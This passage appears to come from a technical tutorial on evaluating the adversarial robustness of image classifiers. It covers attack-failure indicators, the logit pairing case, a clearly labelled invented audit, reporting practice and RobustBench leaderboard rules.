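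An evaluator can check the attack by enlarging the budget until the limit on robust accuracy is known in advance. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier assigns that square a single class, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, as in the earlier test on ballots, the accuracy should reach zero. Higher accuracy in either case means the attack is failing.

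A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient attack, so it should find fewer errors and hardly any new ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an exception, k-winners-take-all, the defence mentioned earlier that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Square Attack beat every gradient attack on this network. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

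Randomised classifiers can defeat gradient-free attacks too. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the classifier's random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably contains an error. A new attack should also be tested on a model with known weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and a classifier that passes every test may still fail against an untried attack.

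### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned much of this advice into automatic checks, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | Triggers when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random changes |
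| Silent success | The search passes through an error but ends at a right prediction | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total progress | Add steps or enlarge them |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the simplified model used in the search but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the search |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack finds no error even without a budget | Change the objective |

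Silent success comes from a programming choice that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of all four of the most widely used Python attack libraries. It is also the easiest failure to fix, because the attack has already found an input that the model misclassifies.

An attack can use an approximate derivative against, for example, a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG file. The rounding in JPEG compression has no useful slope, but the compressed image looks almost the same as the original. The attack therefore runs the real compression when it computes the prediction, but treats the compression as leaving the image unchanged when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

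The evaluator first tests about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either would make a full run pointless. After the full run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and nothing else explains the failure, the last step is to run an unconstrained attack.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks and repairs to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the original attack, under two versions of Auto-PGD, and after the repairs.

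| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
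| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Cross-entropy failed on defensive distillation and DLR failed on the detector, so neither objective was reliable alone. An evaluator who ran both and kept the lower figure would have come within three points of the repaired result on four of the seven defences. The repairs made a large difference on the other three, whose gradients were noisy, random or missing.

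The team chose defences that earlier work had broken, so these results show that the indicators can detect known failures, but not how often they raise false alarms. No indicator triggered on either of two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. But the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of the six robust models the team tested next, and they concluded that those evaluations were unreliable.

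That conclusion now looks too strong for at least one of the six, a model by Carmon and colleagues. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.53% in 2020. Croce and colleagues give the same figure in the current RobustBench model list, which includes lower results from outside attacks. Searching the whole pixel range is a different problem from searching within 8/255, and one failure in ten images triggers the indicator.

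The check for unstable predictions can also depend on the scale of the logits. When a two-class model is confident and right, the cross-entropy is roughly exp(−m), where m is the margin. If the random points change the margin by 0.02, the loss therefore changes by about 2%. If all logits are multiplied by 10, the same points change the loss by about 20%, which triggers the check even though every predicted class is the same.

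### The case of logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained classifiers to give similar logits to pairs of images. When each pair was a clean image and its perturbed version, they reported that accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed methods that take less compute and need no perturbed images. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

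The attack on an ImageNet model described at the start covered only the version with perturbed images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three versions. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits with a max-norm budget of 0.3. The gradient-free attack ran once per image.

| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | Gradient-free attack | PGD, 200 large steps | The same, 10,000 random starts |
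|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The gradient-free attack beat the standard PGD attack by 16.5 points on logit squeezing and 17.6 on clean logit pairing, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. After Mosbach and colleagues tuned the step size and number of steps, PGD was the stronger attack again, so the warning sign disappeared. But the robustness estimates were still 34 points too high for logit squeezing and 25 for clean logit pairing, and an evaluator who stopped there would have judged two nearly worthless defences to be moderately robust.

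The loss still had many local maxima, so most searches stopped short of the highest loss. For individual images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 searches and marked ln 10, or 2.30, above which a ten-class prediction must be wrong. On some images, only searches from a good starting point ended above that line. If one search in 1,000 succeeds, 100 random starts have a 9.5% chance of finding an error, and 10,000 starts have a 99.995% chance.

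Adversarial logit pairing withstood attacks on the digits but not on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. There, a stronger targeted attack reduced the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%. A defence that survives a thorough test on one dataset therefore still needs testing on others.

### An invented audit

The following audit is invented. A ten-class model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and the budget is 8/255 in the max norm.

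| Attack | Images still right under this attack | Images still right under every attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 900 |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 20 steps | 640 | 640 |
| The same, logits divided by 10 | 520 | 505 |
| PGD on the margin, 100 steps, 5 starts | 470 | 455 |
| One search per wrong class, 100 steps each | 440 | 432 |
| The same, 200 steps each | 439 | 431 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 560 | 430 |

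After the first attack, the loss is flat on 210 of the 640 images still classified correctly, which suggests masked gradients. Dividing the logits by 10 produces 135 new errors, nearly all of them among those 210. On some of the remaining images, the loss has risen well above its clean value but the predicted class has not changed. The margin search and the class-by-class search produce another 73 errors. Doubling the steps adds one error and Square Attack adds one more, so the evaluator stops and reports a robust accuracy of at most 43.0%.

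The last column counts an image as right only if it survives every attack:

estimated robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ min over attacks a of I( f(xᵢ + δᵢₐ) = yᵢ )

where δᵢₐ is the perturbation that attack a finds for image i, and the zero perturbation counts as one of the attacks. The strongest single attack gives 43.9%, which is close, but only because the last few attacks break mostly the same images.

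Accuracy averaged over the six attacks is 51.2%, but this does not describe the result of any real attacker, who would use whichever attack works. Adding a seventh attack that does nothing raises the average to 56.7%, so a developer could improve the score by adding weak attacks. The error can be much larger, as when the four parts of AutoAttack left the Pang model with accuracies of 89.48%, 0%, 0% and 35.82%. These average 31.3%, although the model's robust accuracy is zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks.

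Averaging losses also hides errors. In the earlier ten-class example, the model predicted the right class under perturbation A, with a loss of 1.66, and the wrong class under perturbation B, with a loss of 0.80. The average loss of 1.23 does not show that one of the perturbations succeeded.

### What to report

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many published tests still use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Readers can detect these problems only if the report includes enough detail. A useful report on the invented audit would contain the following.

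| Item | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% | Some defences cause many errors on clean inputs |
| Robust accuracy | At most 43.0%, on 1,000 images | An attack gives only an upper bound |
| Budget and norm | 8/255, max norm, pixels from 0 to 1 | Another budget or norm can reverse a ranking |
| Attacks | Objective, steps, step size and random starts for each | Others can repeat the test and strengthen it |
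| Accuracy curve | 12% at 16/255, 1% at 32/255, 0% at 64/255 | Shows that the attack works when the budget is large |
| Spread of margins | 70 of the 430 survivors kept less than a tenth of their clean margin | Reveals near misses |
| Loss, with its logit scale | Mean of 1.31, with a temperature fitted to clean held-out images | The same predictions can give almost any loss |

Robust accuracy measured on a small sample of images can be far off. The Carmon model's robust accuracy is 52% on the 50 images used in the RobustBench package's tutorial, but 59.53% on the full test set. The standard error with 50 images is about 7 points, compared with 1.6 points in the audit.

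The spread of margins should also not depend on the logit scale. Dividing each margin by its clean value, as in the table, removes that dependence.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 models trained to resist max-norm perturbations were underconfident. The models' average calibration error was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, and fitting a temperature removed much of the difference. Part of any gap in cross-entropy between two such models may therefore come from the scale of their logits, so it helps to report that scale with the loss. The researchers also found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer, so a breakdown by class is worth adding.

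Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. They also ask developers to release their code and trained models, and to compare a new defence with the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for an old one. For example, if a paper claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, developers should compare the new defence with the 80% figure.

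### RobustBench's current rules

For each model, RobustBench tracks the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has achieved. Its organisers run AutoAttack on submitted models and invite outsiders to send in lower accuracies from attacks designed for a particular defence. The CIFAR leaderboards use a max-norm budget of 8/255 or a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and the ImageNet leaderboard uses a max-norm budget of 4/255.

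The current rules keep the three restrictions from 2020. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, its predictions must not involve randomness, and it must not run an optimisation loop during prediction. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, and no standard attack tests them reliably. The restrictions make the ranking more trustworthy but exclude some defences that may work, including randomised ones with proven guarantees.

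A submission to the leaderboard includes the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack, the budget, the architecture and whether the developers used extra training data. The developers must also provide a public paper and the trained model, though they may ask the organisers to keep the model private. The standard form has no field for the loss, the margins or the accuracy at other budgets. The CIFAR-10 model in first place, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, could therefore rank lower at 4/255 or 16/255, and the leaderboard would not show it.
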